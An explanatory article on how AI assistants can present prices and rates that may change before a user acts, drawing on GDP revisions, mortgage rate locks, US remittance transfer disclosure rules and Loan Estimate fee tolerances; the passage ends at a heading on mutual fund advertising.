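# How AI assistants should present figures that may change before the user acts

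## Why a correct figure can be wrong by the time someone acts on it

People ask AI assistants what things cost or earn, such as an air fare, the interest on a loan, the fee for sending money abroad or the return on a savings plan. The assistant may take the figure from a web page, a seller's live system or its training data. The user may act on it seconds or weeks later, and by then it can be wrong even though the assistant made no mistake. Lenders, securities dealers and statistical agencies faced the same problem long before chatbots existed, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

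### Volatile, conditional and provisional figures

A volatile figure is correct when someone reads it but can change with a market or a seller's pricing. For example, an airline may raise a fare between the search and the booking. A conditional figure, such as a mortgage rate that a lender offers to borrowers with a given credit score, applies only to people who meet its stated conditions. Even if it never changes, it can mislead a reader who doesn't meet them.

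A provisional figure is a first or partial measurement that its publisher expects to revise, such as an early estimate of economic growth. The measurement can change even though the events it covers are over. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026), put growth for July to September 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because the agency had revised investment and consumer spending upwards. The difference was large enough to affect decisions. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reported that the stronger figure could give the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, more room to raise interest rates.

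The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has published four values for US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) lists successive estimates of 2.0%, 1.6% and 2.1%, and by 30 September BEA had raised the figure to 2.5%. Someone who looked it up after each release would have found a different number each time, and each would have been correct as BEA's latest estimate.

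A figure can be volatile, conditional and provisional at once. The rate a lender quotes to a couple who have just asked about a home loan is all three. It is volatile because mortgage rates can change daily and sometimes hourly, according to *What's a lock-in or a rate lock on a mortgage?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It is conditional on the couple's credit score, loan size and down payment. It is provisional because the lender based it on an undocumented income and an unappraised home value, and expects to recalculate it when the paperwork arrives. Dealing with one source of change leaves the others in place. Locking the rate protects the couple against market changes, but a missed credit card payment can still raise it.

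This problem is different from the more familiar one of an assistant not knowing the right figure in the first place. An assistant can read a share price correctly at 10:00 and the price can be out of date at 10:01. A better search tool would help the assistant find the right price, but it wouldn't stop the price from changing afterwards. The two problems look alike to the user. A mortgage rate of 6.25% was close to the US average in late 2025, so an assistant that gave it then was right, although the figure later went out of date. An assistant that takes the same figure from an old page or from training and gives it as the current average in December 2026 is wrong.

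### Firm quotes, indicative quotes and as-of times

A firm quote is a price the seller must honour for a stated time, while an indicative quote is given for information and does not bind the seller. Under FINRA's *5220. Offers at Stated Prices*, a rule from the self-regulatory body for US securities dealers, a dealer may not offer to trade at a stated price unless it is prepared to trade at that price and on the conditions it states. "Backing away" is the rule's term for publishing a supposedly firm price and then qualifying it when a buyer calls. The rule also requires dealers to identify correctly what kind of quotation they are giving. In currency trading, GFXC, the committee of central banks and market firms behind the voluntary FX Global Code, also asks firms to make clear whether their prices are "firm or merely indicative".

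Even a firm quote can hold only briefly and under limited conditions. FINRA accepts that dealers change their quotations constantly, and normally expects a dealer to honour one only for a standard unit of trading, unless the dealer has marked the price otherwise. A home buyer's closest equivalent is a rate lock, which typically lasts 30, 45 or 60 days. CFPB explains that the lock holds only if the loan closes in time and the application stays the same. Extending it can be expensive, and it can prevent the borrower from getting a lower rate if market rates fall.

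Quoting a price doesn't oblige anyone to honor it, but an assistant can also say whether the seller is committed to that price, and until when. Without this information, a user can't tell a rate that a lender has locked from an average in a news report.

Every changeable figure also has an as-of time, the date and time at which it was true at its source. This can be well before the assistant answers. The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026), published on Saturday 5 December, reported the weekly average for 30-year loans that the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac had announced on Thursday. On Friday the government reported far fewer jobs than forecasters expected, and bond markets responded at once. Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data* reported that its own index fell 0.07 percentage point that day, to 7.37%. An assistant that found the Vindicator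 article on Saturday would have had a figure from before Friday's fall, even though the article was published that day.

A dated figure also needs a source. In the same episode, the two averages differ by 0.16 percentage points because they are different indexes, which comes to about $33 a month on a $300,000 loan. An assistant that used one index on Monday and the other on Tuesday could report a jump in rates that never happened.

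A figure becomes stale when it has probably changed since its as-of time by enough to matter to the user. Staleness therefore depends on the user's purpose as well as the figure's age. Friday's fall of 0.07 point was worth about $14 a month on a $300,000 loan, which hardly matters to someone wondering whether to start looking at houses but might matter a good deal to a borrower choosing between two lenders that afternoon.

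### A $300,000 mortgage, answered three ways

Suppose that on 1 December 2025 a user asks an assistant what a $300,000, 30-year fixed mortgage would cost. For a loan of P dollars over n months at a monthly rate r, the payment is

P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Monthly principal and interest on a $300,000 loan repaid over 30 years come to about $1,847 at an annual rate of 6.25% and about $1,946 at 6.75%. The half-point increase adds about $99 a month, or roughly $35,500 over the life of the loan.

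The shortest answer gives the bare figure:

> Your payment would be about $1,847 a month.

The user cannot see that the payment figure depends on an interest rate, or which rate was used. A buyer with a limit of $1,900 might rely on the figure to sign a purchase contract, put off locking a rate, and then find that the payment has risen above the limit. Another might get a quote of $1,946 from a lender and conclude that the lender is overcharging, when the difference reflects the buyer's credit score. A third might forget about property tax and insurance.

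A second answer surrounds the same figure with warnings:

> Based on typical assumptions, a mortgage payment might be around $1,847 a month. Your actual costs could differ significantly depending on factors such as market conditions, your lender and your personal circumstances, and rates can change without notice. This is general information, not financial advice, and I recommend consulting a qualified professional before making any financial decision.

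Every sentence in the answer is defensible, but the answer as a whole helps the user very little. A notice is any set of words or marks that tells the reader a figure may change. Most of the notice here is disclaimer, which is standard wording repeated whatever the figure, and it would fit a car loan or a pension equally well. The rest is hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the confidence of a statement. The hedge "might be somewhere around" is badly placed because it applies to the payment, which follows exactly from the rate. Only the rate is uncertain, and the answer never gives it. A user who skips the warnings can make the same mistakes as if the figure had been given without them. A user who takes them seriously may decide that the payment could be anything and give up a purchase they could easily have afforded.

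The third answer is shorter than the second:

> Principal and interest would be about $1,847 a month at 6.25%, which is close to the national average as of 1 December 2025. Your own rate will depend on your credit, income and down payment. Rates can change daily, and an increase of half a percentage point would raise the payment to about $1,946. Before you commit to a price, you may want to check the rate again and ask the lender what it would cost to lock it until closing.

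This user could still easily mistake $1,946 for the worst case, although the half-point rise only shows how sensitive the payment is to the rate and isn't a forecast. Because the answer mentions only a rise, it might also hurry someone into locking a rate just before rates fall. Freddie Mac's averages in The Vindicator, converted to payments with the formula, show that both errors would have cost money over the following year.

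| Date | Average 30-year rate | Payment on $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | 6.19% | $1,835 |
| Low point, before late February 2026 | 5.98% | $1,795 |
| 15 October 2026 | 7.40% | $2,077 |
| 3 December 2026 | 7.21% | $2,038 |

A buyer who waited until February could have paid $52 a month less than the assistant's figure, while one still searching the following December would have paid $191 more, almost twice the increase in the example. If the assistant had given the effect of a half-point move in both directions, it would not have seemed to forecast a rise, though the user would have had one more number to read. The user would still not have known how likely a full-point move was.

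Despite its faults, the third answer is useful because it tells the user the rate behind the payment and the date of that rate. If a headline later reports 7%, the user can compare it with the rate they were given. A user who had only the payment figure would have no rate to compare.

### Five things a notice can tell the reader

The mortgage example yields a checklist. No regulator or standards body issued it; it is a working tool for comparing disclosure rules, experiments and chatbot answers that otherwise have little in common. A notice can tell the reader:

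1. when the figure was true;
2. what could change it;
3. by how much it could change;
4. how long it holds;
5. what the reader can do, such as lock it, recheck it or set a limit on what to pay.

The bare answer covers none of these five points. The answer full of warnings covers the second, but too generally to be useful, and its advice to consult a professional is a weak version of the fifth. The dated answer covers all five to some degree, although "can change daily" is vague about how long the figure will hold. A lender could be more specific by giving the date a rate lock expires.

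The list also applies to figures for things nobody can buy. BEA labelled its 3.4% an "advance estimate" and gave 25 November as the date of the next one, so readers knew when to check again. The likely size of a revision is harder to convey. In a reliability review, BEA (2026) described updates to growth estimates as generally small and unlikely to alter the overall picture. BEA (2023) put the average revision, ignoring its direction, at 0.5 percentage point after one month, 0.6 after two and 1.2 by the latest estimate. These averages are more useful than the general description because they would have prepared readers for the first-quarter changes. They also show that the 0.9-point revision in November was unusually large for a single month. But they can mislead a reader who takes them for upper limits.

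The remaining items also vary in how much an assistant can find out. The as-of time is usually on the source page. Conditions often are too, although the assistant may not know whether the user meets them unless it asks. If the seller hasn't promised to hold a price, it may be impossible to know how long it will last, and the assistant should say that it could change at any moment. Sometimes the law provides part of the answer. For example, it limits how far certain charges on a US mortgage estimate may rise.

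A notice can fail by giving too little information or too much. If it gives too little, the user treats an indicative price as a firm one and commits money to it. A user given too much may be alarmed by an ordinary price movement, or may learn to skip the notice because it looks the same every time, and so miss it when it matters. Adding all five items to every number would make this second failure more likely. A stated range may also affect how much people trust the figure, which researchers have tested by experiment. The right amount of information depends partly on what the user is about to do. Someone idly comparing towns to live in needs little more than the rate and its date. A buyer who intends to sign a contract that evening probably most needs the sentence about the lock.

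## The "estimated" label on international money transfers

People who send money abroad usually want to know what the transfer will cost and how much will arrive. Both figures depend on a volatile exchange rate and often on fees that other banks deduct along the way. In the United States, the remittance rule (sections 1005.30 to 1005.36 of Regulation E) requires providers to give exact figures by default and lists the situations in which they may estimate. Simply warning customers that the figures may change isn't enough. The rule took effect in October 2013 and covers most electronic transfers of more than $15 from US consumers to people or businesses abroad. Before then, according to the CFPB's *Remittance Transfers Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (Regulation E)* (2020), such transfers were largely outside federal consumer protection law.

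### Exact figures before payment

By default, CFPB's *§ 1005.31 Disclosures* requires a provider to disclose several figures when a customer asks to send money to a particular person, before the customer pays. They include the amount of the transfer, the provider's own fees, the total, the exchange rate and the amount the recipient will get. The provider may not describe the rate as "unknown", "floating" or "to be determined". The receipt must also give the date on which the money will be available, which can't be an estimate or a range. If the money could arrive at any time from 3 to 10 January, the provider must give 10 January, although it may add "may be available sooner".

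The figures must be accurate when the customer pays. Until then they are only an indicative quote, because the provider doesn't have to hold them. If the rate changes while the customer is deciding, the provider must give new figures before accepting the money. These rules don't apply when someone only asks for the day's rate for sending money to Mexico, which is probably closer to what people ask an AI assistant.

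Even an exact figure can overstate what arrives. An amendment in the Federal Register (2013) let providers omit some recipient-bank fees and foreign taxes if they included a disclaimer that the recipient might get less. In one example from CFPB's *Comment for 1005.33*, a customer sends $120 and the recipient's bank deducts a $20 incoming wire fee. If the provider gave the disclaimer, the customer has no claim against it for the missing $20.

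### When a provider may estimate

Money transfer companies can give exact figures more easily than banks can. They usually have their own staff or agents at both ends, so they can know the rate and fees in advance. Banks pass payments through other banks, and the last one in the chain may set the exchange rate only when it credits the recipient's account. In 2017 banks made 4.2% of consumer transfers but sent 43% of the money. The CFPB put the average bank transfer at more than $6,500, against about $381 for money transfer companies, so a 1% error in a bank's estimate would typically cost someone $65.

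CFPB's *§ 1005.32 Estimates* lists the exceptions. A provider may estimate if the recipient country's laws make an exact figure impossible, for example because the government sets the rate each day and the recipient collects the money the day after it is sent. A provider may also estimate for transfers through some payment links between governments if the foreign central bank sets the rate after the provider has sent the money. A currency tied to the dollar by law doesn't qualify, because the provider can work out the rate. The CFPB publishes a list of qualifying countries, which providers can rely on unless they know that an exact figure is possible.

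The second exception covers transfers that the customer schedules at least five business days ahead. The provider must use the rate it would have given for an immediate transfer on the day of scheduling. The figure is therefore not a forecast for the day of the transfer, though the word "estimated" might suggest one.

Until July 2020 banks and credit unions had a broader exception, which let them estimate rates and outside fees that they couldn't determine for reasons beyond their control. CFPB replaced it with two narrower ones:

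- A bank may estimate the exchange rate if it made no more than 1,000 transfers to that country, paid out in local currency, in the previous calendar year.
- A bank may estimate the fees that intermediaries deduct if it made no more than 500 transfers to the recipient's bank in that year, or if a federal law prevents it from finding out the exact fees.

In both cases the money must come from the customer's account with the bank, and the bank must be unable to determine the exact figure. A bank generally can't claim to be unable if it has a direct banking relationship with the institution that sets the rate. Every relevant transfer counts toward the limits, whether or not the bank estimated anything. A bank that made 700 transfers to a country using estimated rates and 400 using exact ones is over the limit of 1,000. It then has a transition period that can last six months or until the following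 1 January, whichever is later.

The rule also limits how a provider can estimate. For the exchange rate, the provider may use the latest rate from whoever will set the final rate, or the latest public wholesale rate adjusted for the provider's usual margin. If the wholesale rate is 12.50 pesos to the dollar and the provider usually keeps 0.25, its estimate should be 12.25. For intermediary fees, it may use the fees from its last transfer to the same bank or those on a typical route. Outside the exception for scheduled transfers, the rule allows other methods only if the recipient gets at least as much as the provider disclosed, which gives providers that use them a good reason to estimate low.

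The word "Estimated", or something similar, must appear close to each figure it applies to, as in "Total to Recipient (Est.)". A general warning at the bottom of the page would not be enough. Labeling each figure lets the customer see which ones may change and which are fixed, a distinction missing from the overcautious mortgage answer in the previous section.

### A 1,000-euro transfer scheduled two weeks ahead

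In an example from the official commentary, a customer with a dollar account asks a bank on 1 February to wire 1,000 euros on 15 February. The bank agrees to fix the amount in euros, so the cost in dollars is uncertain. The commentary gives no exchange rates, so suppose that a dollar buys 0.80 euros on 1 February and 0.79 on 15 February, that the bank charges a flat $10 and that no other bank deducts a fee.

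| Line on the form | 1 February | Final receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer amount | $1,250.00 (estimated) | $1,265.82 |
| Transfer fee | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Total | $1,260.00 (estimated) | $1,275.82 |
| Exchange rate | US$1 = 0.80 EUR (estimated) | US$1 = 0.79 EUR |
| Total to recipient | 1,000.00 EUR | 1,000.00 EUR |

The customer pays $15.82 more than the first form showed. If the bank charged 1% instead of a flat fee, the fee would also be an estimate and would rise from $12.50 to $12.66. If the customer had chosen to send exactly $1,250, the dollar figures would be exact, but the recipient would get 987.50 euros instead of an estimated 1,000.

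CFPB's *§ 1005.36 Transfers scheduled before the date of transfer* requires the bank to send an accurate receipt no later than one business day after the transfer. If the customer's account is with the same bank, the receipt can come with the next account statement. The bank can't use this receipt to change a figure that wasn't an estimate or based on one, so a fee stated as exactly $10 has to stay at $10. For regular transfers, the bank must send an updated receipt before it raises its fee, for example from $20 to $30, but it doesn't have to warn the customer when an estimated exchange rate changes.

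Customers can normally cancel a transfer within 30 minutes of paying, as long as the recipient hasn't yet received the money. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*, the provider must then refund everything, including its fees, within three business days. For the euro transfer, the customer can cancel up to three business days before 15 February, but the accurate receipt comes after that deadline. The customer could check the rate just before the deadline, but it could still move in the last three business days. The form shows the date of the estimate and explains how to cancel, but it doesn't show how far the rate might move.

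The label also affects what the customer can claim. In another example from the commentary, a receipt shows that a relative in Mexico will get 1,180 pesos, but the relative gets only 1,150 because the paying agent used a lower rate. This is an error if the 1,180 was an exact figure. *§ 1005.33 Procedures for resolving errors*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the customer 180 days from the promised date to report it. The provider then has 90 days to investigate, and if it finds an error, it must refund the shortfall or deliver it to the relative at no extra cost.

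If the 1,180 had been a permitted estimate, the same shortfall would not count as an error unless the provider had used an improper method. The label therefore shifts the risk of a rate change from the provider to the customer. The rule doesn't limit how far the final amount can differ from an estimate, whereas US mortgage rules limit how far some estimated fees can rise.

### What people understood by "estimated"

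The Federal Reserve Board, which was responsible for the rule before the CFPB, hired the research company ICF Macro to develop and test the forms. The company began with six focus groups of people who sent money abroad at least once a year (ICF Macro, 2011). It then interviewed 29 people individually in New York, Atlanta and Bethesda, Maryland, and revised the forms after each round of interviews. Twenty of them mainly spoke a language other than English at home. Each person imagined sending $100 to Mexico and reviewed sample forms. At the end, they saw another form that marked the exchange rate and the peso amounts as estimated.

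All 29 people understood that the actual amounts might be different, and most thought the exchange rate would be the reason. But two of the ten people in New York expected the company to choose whichever rate suited it best, so that the recipient would always get less than the form showed. In Bethesda, a few of the nine doubted that the recipient would ever get more, although most thought the amount could turn out higher or lower.

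The researchers kept the word "estimated" through all three rounds, but they had to reword the date line on the same form twice. The first version was "available on or before", which four out of ten people took to mean that the recipient couldn't collect the money after that date. Only one person in ten understood the second version, "available by", and most thought that the money couldn't arrive early. All nine people in the last round understood "date available" followed by "may be available sooner", and the rule still allows that wording.

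The researchers also had to reword the cancellation notice. Most people who read that they might have "the right to cancel" didn't expect to get the transfer fee back. When the notice instead mentioned a right to cancel "for a full refund", three out of four people expected to get it back. These forms gave people 24 hours to cancel, but the final rule requires only 30 minutes.

People misunderstood figures without the label in a different way. Nearly everyone thought the figures on the form they got before paying were exact. In the first two rounds, most people expected them to hold for the rest of the day. In the third, about half thought they might change after an hour. One person thought the terms were good for 180 days, because the form gave customers 180 days to report a problem. The rule doesn't guarantee the figures for any period before payment. ICF Macro's forms didn't mention how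 long the figures would hold, so people guessed.

These interviews show that people can explain the word "estimated" when asked about it. They can't show whether the label makes people compare providers, postpone a transfer or trust a company less, because the researchers didn't give separate groups forms that were identical except for the label. Everyone saw the estimated form last, outside the imaginary transactions, and it also differed from the standard receipt in the wording or date of availability. The interviews also can't show how many people would notice the label, and very few people in the focus groups said they read the whole of a receipt carefully.

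### Whether exact figures drive providers away

Banks and credit unions argued that strictly requiring exact figures could leave customers with fewer ways to send money. The CFPB partly agreed, and in 2014 it extended the original exception for banks by five years because it believed some providers would otherwise stop sending certain transfers. Before the 2020 changes, industry groups told the agency that compliance costs had led many credit unions and community banks to limit their transfers or leave the market.

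The 2020 exceptions were the CFPB's main answer. Because the limits apply separately to each country and each receiving bank, a bank can keep serving rarely used destinations with estimates but must give exact figures on its busiest routes. The rule normally exempts providers below a certain number of transfers a year, and the CFPB also raised that threshold from 100 to 500. As a result, customers of the smallest providers lost any right under the rule to an exact figure or a labelled estimate.

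Consumer groups opposed both changes. The National Consumer Law Center argued that the disclosures work as promises, and that the rule weakens them whenever it lets a provider give "an estimate rather than a promise" (NCLC, 2020). The groups also cited CFPB's finding that about 80% of the banks and 75% of the credit unions offering transfers were already below the old limit of 100. The rule is therefore less likely to have burdened most small institutions, although some may have kept their numbers down to avoid it. The industry's account came from the companies that bear the costs, but the consumer groups' figures don't show how many providers had already stopped offering transfers.

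eCFR's *§ 1005.32 Estimates*, current to 17 August 2026, lists no amendment to the exceptions after June 2020. A later proposal, CFPB's *Remittance Transfers Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (Regulation E)* (2024), dealt with the form's statement about where customers can complain.

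## Mortgage estimates and the limits on how far they may rise

Anyone who applies for a mortgage in the United States gets a Loan Estimate, a form that lists the rate, the monthly payment and the closing costs. Sections 1026.19(e) and 1026.37 of Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit disclosures, govern the form. If certain fees rise too far, the lender has to pay the excess, whereas the customer bears any change in a money transfer figure labeled "estimated".

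The form has applied to most new mortgages since October 2015, according to CFPB's 2020 assessment of the rule, *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act*. The lender or broker must provide it within three business days of an application, which consists of the borrower's name, income and social security number, the property's address and estimated value, and the loan amount. CFPB amended the rule four times between 2015 and 2018 and still had section 1026.19 and its official commentary on its website in September 2026.

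A figure that a lender provides before the Loan Estimate gives the customer much less protection. If the lender writes out an estimate for a particular customer at this stage, section 1026.19 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires a disclaimer at the top that begins "Your actual rate, payment, and costs could be higher". The lender owes the customer nothing if the actual amounts are higher than the estimate.

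### How the form marks what can change

The CFPB's *Content of disclosures for certain mortgage transactions (Loan Estimate)* prescribes the form almost line by line. The top of the first page shows whether the interest rate is locked and, if so, the date, time and time zone at which the lock ends. The form includes a warning beside this that the rate, points and lender credits can change before closing unless the borrower locks the rate. Points are upfront fees for a lower rate, and lender credits are contributions from the lender towards closing costs.

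The same part of the form gives the date and time when the other closing-cost estimates expire. The lender normally has to keep them open for ten business days. If the borrower decides to go ahead after they expire, the lender may issue new ones.

Further down, a table lists the loan amount, the interest rate and the monthly principal and interest, and answers the question "Can this amount increase after closing?" for each. If the answer is yes, the form shows when the amount can change and the highest figure it can reach. For an adjustable-rate loan, a second table shows the index that the rate follows, the margin added to it, and the limits on the first change and on later ones.

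These two parts of the form cover different periods, and a reader can easily mix them up. A borrower with an unlocked fixed-rate loan sees "no" beside the interest rate because the rate can't rise after closing, but it can still rise before then, as soon as the next morning.

### Three groups of closing costs

The lender's duty depends on the kind of charge.

| Limit on increases | Charges covered |
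|---|---|
| No increase | Fees of the lender, the broker and their affiliates; required services for which the borrower can't choose the provider, often including the appraisal; transfer taxes |
| 10% on the group's total | Government recording fees; required services from unaffiliated companies that the borrower picked from the lender's list |
| No fixed limit | Prepaid interest; insurance premiums; property taxes; deposits for future tax and insurance bills; companies that the borrower found independently; services the lender doesn't require |

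The limits roughly follow how much control the lender has over the price. A lender sets its own fee and can be held to it, but it doesn't set the premium for home insurance. For charges without a fixed limit, CFPB's *Amendments to Federal Mortgage Disclosure Requirements* (2017) explains that an estimate is in good faith if it matched the best information reasonably available to the lender at the time. The borrower may therefore pay much more than the estimate even if the lender followed the rule.

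The 10% limit applies to the sum of the charges in its group. Suppose that a borrower's charges change as follows:

| Charge | Loan Estimate | Final charge |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's title insurance | $1,100 | $1,150 |
| Settlement agent | $500 | $640 |
| Pest inspection | $150 | $150 |
| Recording fee | $250 | $310 |
| Total | $2,000 | $2,250 |

The estimated fees total $2,000, so the limit is 10% above that, or $2,200. The actual total is $2,250, so the lender must refund $50 to the borrower within 60 days after closing. The settlement agent's fee rose by 28% and the recording fee by 24%, but the limit applies only to the total. If the settlement agent had charged $50 less, the borrower would have paid $2,200, which is $200 more than the estimate, and received no refund.

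### Revised estimates and the final disclosure

A lender can replace an estimate, and with it the limit, if it has a valid reason, but not simply because it guessed too low. The main valid reason is a changed circumstance, meaning that something unexpected happened or that information the lender relied on turned out to be wrong. One example, from the real estate trade publisher firsttuesday, is a borrower who reports an income of $90,000 when the underwriter can confirm only $80,000. Others are a title insurer that goes out of business and a neighbour who files a boundary claim against the property.

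The lender must send the revised estimate within three business days of learning about the change. It can then measure the affected charges against the new figures. In the 10% group, it can do this only if the change raises the group's total by more than 10%. In an example from the official commentary, a lender estimates title fees at $400, and the title company then finds an old claim on the property that takes extra work to clear. The work adds only 5% to the group's total, so the lender must still compare the final charge with the original $400.

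Locking the rate also leads to a revised form, since points and lender credits often depend on the rate. The original rule required lenders to send it on the day of the lock. CFPB's *Amendments to the 2013 Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Rule* (2015) extended the deadline to three business days.

The borrower must receive the final figures, on a matching form called the Closing Disclosure, at least three business days before closing. The lender must restart the three days if it adds a prepayment penalty or changes the type of loan, or if the annual percentage rate (APR) it disclosed becomes inaccurate. The APR combines interest and certain fees into a yearly rate, and for most loans it counts as inaccurate if it is off by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Other changes require only a corrected form at or before closing. An extra $500 in fees on a $300,000 loan moves the APR by less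 than 0.02 point, so the borrower might not see the charge until closing.

Revisions are normal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Releases Assessment of TRID Mortgage Loan Disclosure Rule* summarises a study of about 50,000 mortgages, which may not be representative. Almost 90% of the loans had at least one revision, and the APR changed in more than 40%. The announcement says the interest rate changed in 8% of loans, although the assessment published the same day gives about 12%. When the rate changed, the median change was a quarter of a percentage point up or down.

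### Testing the forms on borrowers

CFPB hired the research company Kleimann Communication Group to help design and test the forms. The company's *Know Before You Owe* (2012) covers the first stage, ten rounds of individual interviews in 2011 and 2012 with consumers and people from the mortgage industry. The researchers revised the forms between rounds. In the later rounds, they asked participants to compare a Loan Estimate with a Closing Disclosure and find what had changed. According to CFPB, both experienced and inexperienced borrowers could identify higher costs, new fees and fees that had moved to another category. The company later interviewed 29 people about Spanish versions and 21 about versions for refinancing.

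The company compared the new forms with the old ones in a controlled experiment in May and June 2013, reported in Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013). It tested 858 people in small groups at 20 sites. About half had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years, and the others intended to within two years. Each person used either the old forms or the new ones, for a fixed-rate or an adjustable-rate loan. Some loans had complicated features such as interest-only payments.

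In an hour-long session, people first chose between two loans and explained why. They then answered questions in four tasks. The researchers scored 39 of these questions as right or wrong.

| Task | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Understand one offer | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Compare an estimate with the final terms | 54.9% | 69.0% |
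| Understand the final terms | 42.1% | 68.5% |
| All 39 questions | 59.3% | 76.2% |

The scoring slightly favoured the new forms, because a wrong answer to one question could make someone skip the next and lose that point too. On the 29 questions that everyone had to answer, the gain was 14.8 percentage points instead of 16.9.

The results for single questions are more useful here than the averages. About 93% of people with either set of forms correctly answered whether the interest rate could change over the life of the loan. Far fewer could find out how much a change might cost them. Only 14.5% of people with the old final forms could give the highest possible monthly payment of principal and interest, compared with 43.0% of people with the new form. Most people with the new form still got the answer wrong, even though they were in a quiet room and had the form in front of them.

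The new form did much worse on one question, which asked people for their estimated settlement charges: 46.3% answered correctly with the new form, compared with 86.2% with the old ones. The CFPB responded by putting closing costs and the cash needed at closing on separate lines. It tried the change in further interviews, but in 2020 it still had no evidence of whether more people could find their closing costs.

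The experiment compared whole sets of forms, so it can't show how much any one notice contributed. None of the 29 questions that everyone answered was about whether a fee could rise before closing, or who would pay if it did. People may use the Loan Estimate without knowing that it limits how far fees may rise.

CFPB's 2020 assessment examined effects on real borrowers. In a national survey, 89% of those who got the old estimate said it was easy to understand, and the share was 1.9 percentage points higher for the new one after CFPB adjusted for differences between borrowers and loans. The share who found the estimate valuable rose by 5.7 points from about 85%. But of the 184 loan officers who responded to a voluntary survey, 41% thought the Loan Estimate confused consumers more than the old forms did, and 29% thought it confused them less.

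Borrowers under the new rule were also more likely to report that their loan terms were different at closing. This could mean that terms changed more often or that the matching forms made changes easier to notice, and a before-and-after survey can't separate the two. CFPB also could not put a dollar value on what borrowers gained from the rule. One result was worse under the new rule, as fewer people whose records showed an adjustable-rate mortgage said that they had one.

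### What borrowers with adjustable rates knew

The rate on an adjustable-rate mortgage follows an index, but most contracts cap how far it can move at each adjustment and over the life of the loan. *Do borrowers know their mortgage terms?* (Bucks and Pence, 2008) compared what borrowers reported about their loans with what lenders reported. Most borrowers seemed to know the basic terms, but those with adjustable rates often underestimated or didn't know how far their rate could move.

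The borrowers' answers come from a 2001 Federal Reserve survey, conducted long before the Loan Estimate was introduced. *Do Homeowners Know Their House Values and Mortgage Terms?* (Bucks and Pence, 2006), an earlier version of the study, explains that the survey included 238 households with adjustable-rate mortgages. Pence's slides on the research, *Why Don't ARM Borrowers Understand their Interest Rates?*, report that 35% of these borrowers didn't know the cap on each rate change, 41% didn't know the lifetime cap and 28% didn't know which index their rate followed.

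Many of the other borrowers were probably wrong about their cap. Forty per cent of borrowers put the cap on each change at one percentage point or less, but lenders reported a cap that low on only 1.5% of loans. The most common cap in the lenders' data was two points. On a $200,000, 30-year loan that starts at 5% and adjusts after the first year, the payment begins at about $1,074 a month. A one-point increase would add about $122 and a two-point increase about $251, so a borrower who mistook a two-point cap for a one-point cap could face a rise about twice the largest they had planned for.

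The comparison can't identify which borrowers were mistaken, because it sets one group's answers against another group's records. The lenders' information was also missing for more than half of the mortgages in their survey, and some borrowers may have known the cap when they signed but forgotten it since. Even so, the gap between 40% and 1.5% is too wide for sampling alone to explain, and the many "don't know" answers also suggest that many borrowers didn't know the cap.

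Borrowers in the lower half of the income distribution would lose a larger share of their income if rates rose, but 41% of them didn't know the cap on each rate change, compared with 25% in the upper half. Bucks and Pence simulated a rate increase of two percentage points in each of two consecutive years. Payments would have risen by less than 5% of income for most borrowers, but about one in ten might have been surprised by a larger rise. Pence concludes that disclosures can help people who don't understand their loans, but not those who look only at the next few payments.

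### Whether limits protect people better than wording

A limit works even for someone who never reads the form. The borrower in the example above gets the $50 back without knowing the 10% rule exists, and a two-point cap holds down the rate of a borrower who has never heard of it. A warning helps only people who notice it, understand it and can act on it, and the results from Kleimann and from Bucks and Pence suggest that many people do not understand it. But none of these studies compares borrowers who have a limit with borrowers who have only a warning. The old forms in Kleimann's experiment already came with limits on fees, though looser ones. The argument for limits therefore rests mainly on how they work.

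One objection is that lenders can protect themselves by estimating high. The rule penalises a lender only when the final charge is above the limit, so a lender unsure of a fee has a reason to round up. If the lender in the example had estimated $2,050 instead of $2,000, the limit would have been $2,255 and the borrower would have received no refund. An inflated estimate does little harm to a borrower working out how much cash to bring to closing, but it does more harm to one comparing lenders, because it makes a cautious lender look more expensive than it is.

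The rule discourages padded estimates in some ways. Lenders must base their estimates on the best information reasonably available, and CFPB's *Comment for 1026.37* applies the same standard to the form as a whole. A lender also can't make room for other charges to rise by listing a service that nobody performs, because the official commentary removes that charge from the estimated total before applying the 10%. Competition should also discourage padding, since a padded estimate could lose the customer. But fewer than a quarter of borrowers in 2017 reported applying to more than one lender, so many had no second estimate to compare. Kleimann's experiment used invented loans, so it couldn't show how often real lenders pad.

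A more serious weakness is that the tolerances do not cover the interest rate, usually the most expensive part of the loan. A quarter-point rise, the median size of the changes the CFPB found, adds about $49 a month to a $300,000 loan at 6.25%, which would cancel out the $50 refund in about a month. A borrower can limit this risk only by locking the rate. An assistant helping someone read a Loan Estimate should therefore start with the line at the top that shows whether the rate is locked and until when, then move on to the fees.

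## The warning that past performance does not guarantee future results

The limits on US mortgage fees protect even borrowers who never read the form. Companies that sell mutual funds, which pool people's money to buy shares or bonds, make no comparable promise about returns, and US rules rely on a warning that readers must apply themselves. The past return in a fund advertisement, such as 8% last year, is usually accurate and won't change. Readers go wrong when they take it as a sign of what the fund will earn next. Projections of future returns come under different rules.

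### What fund advertisements must include

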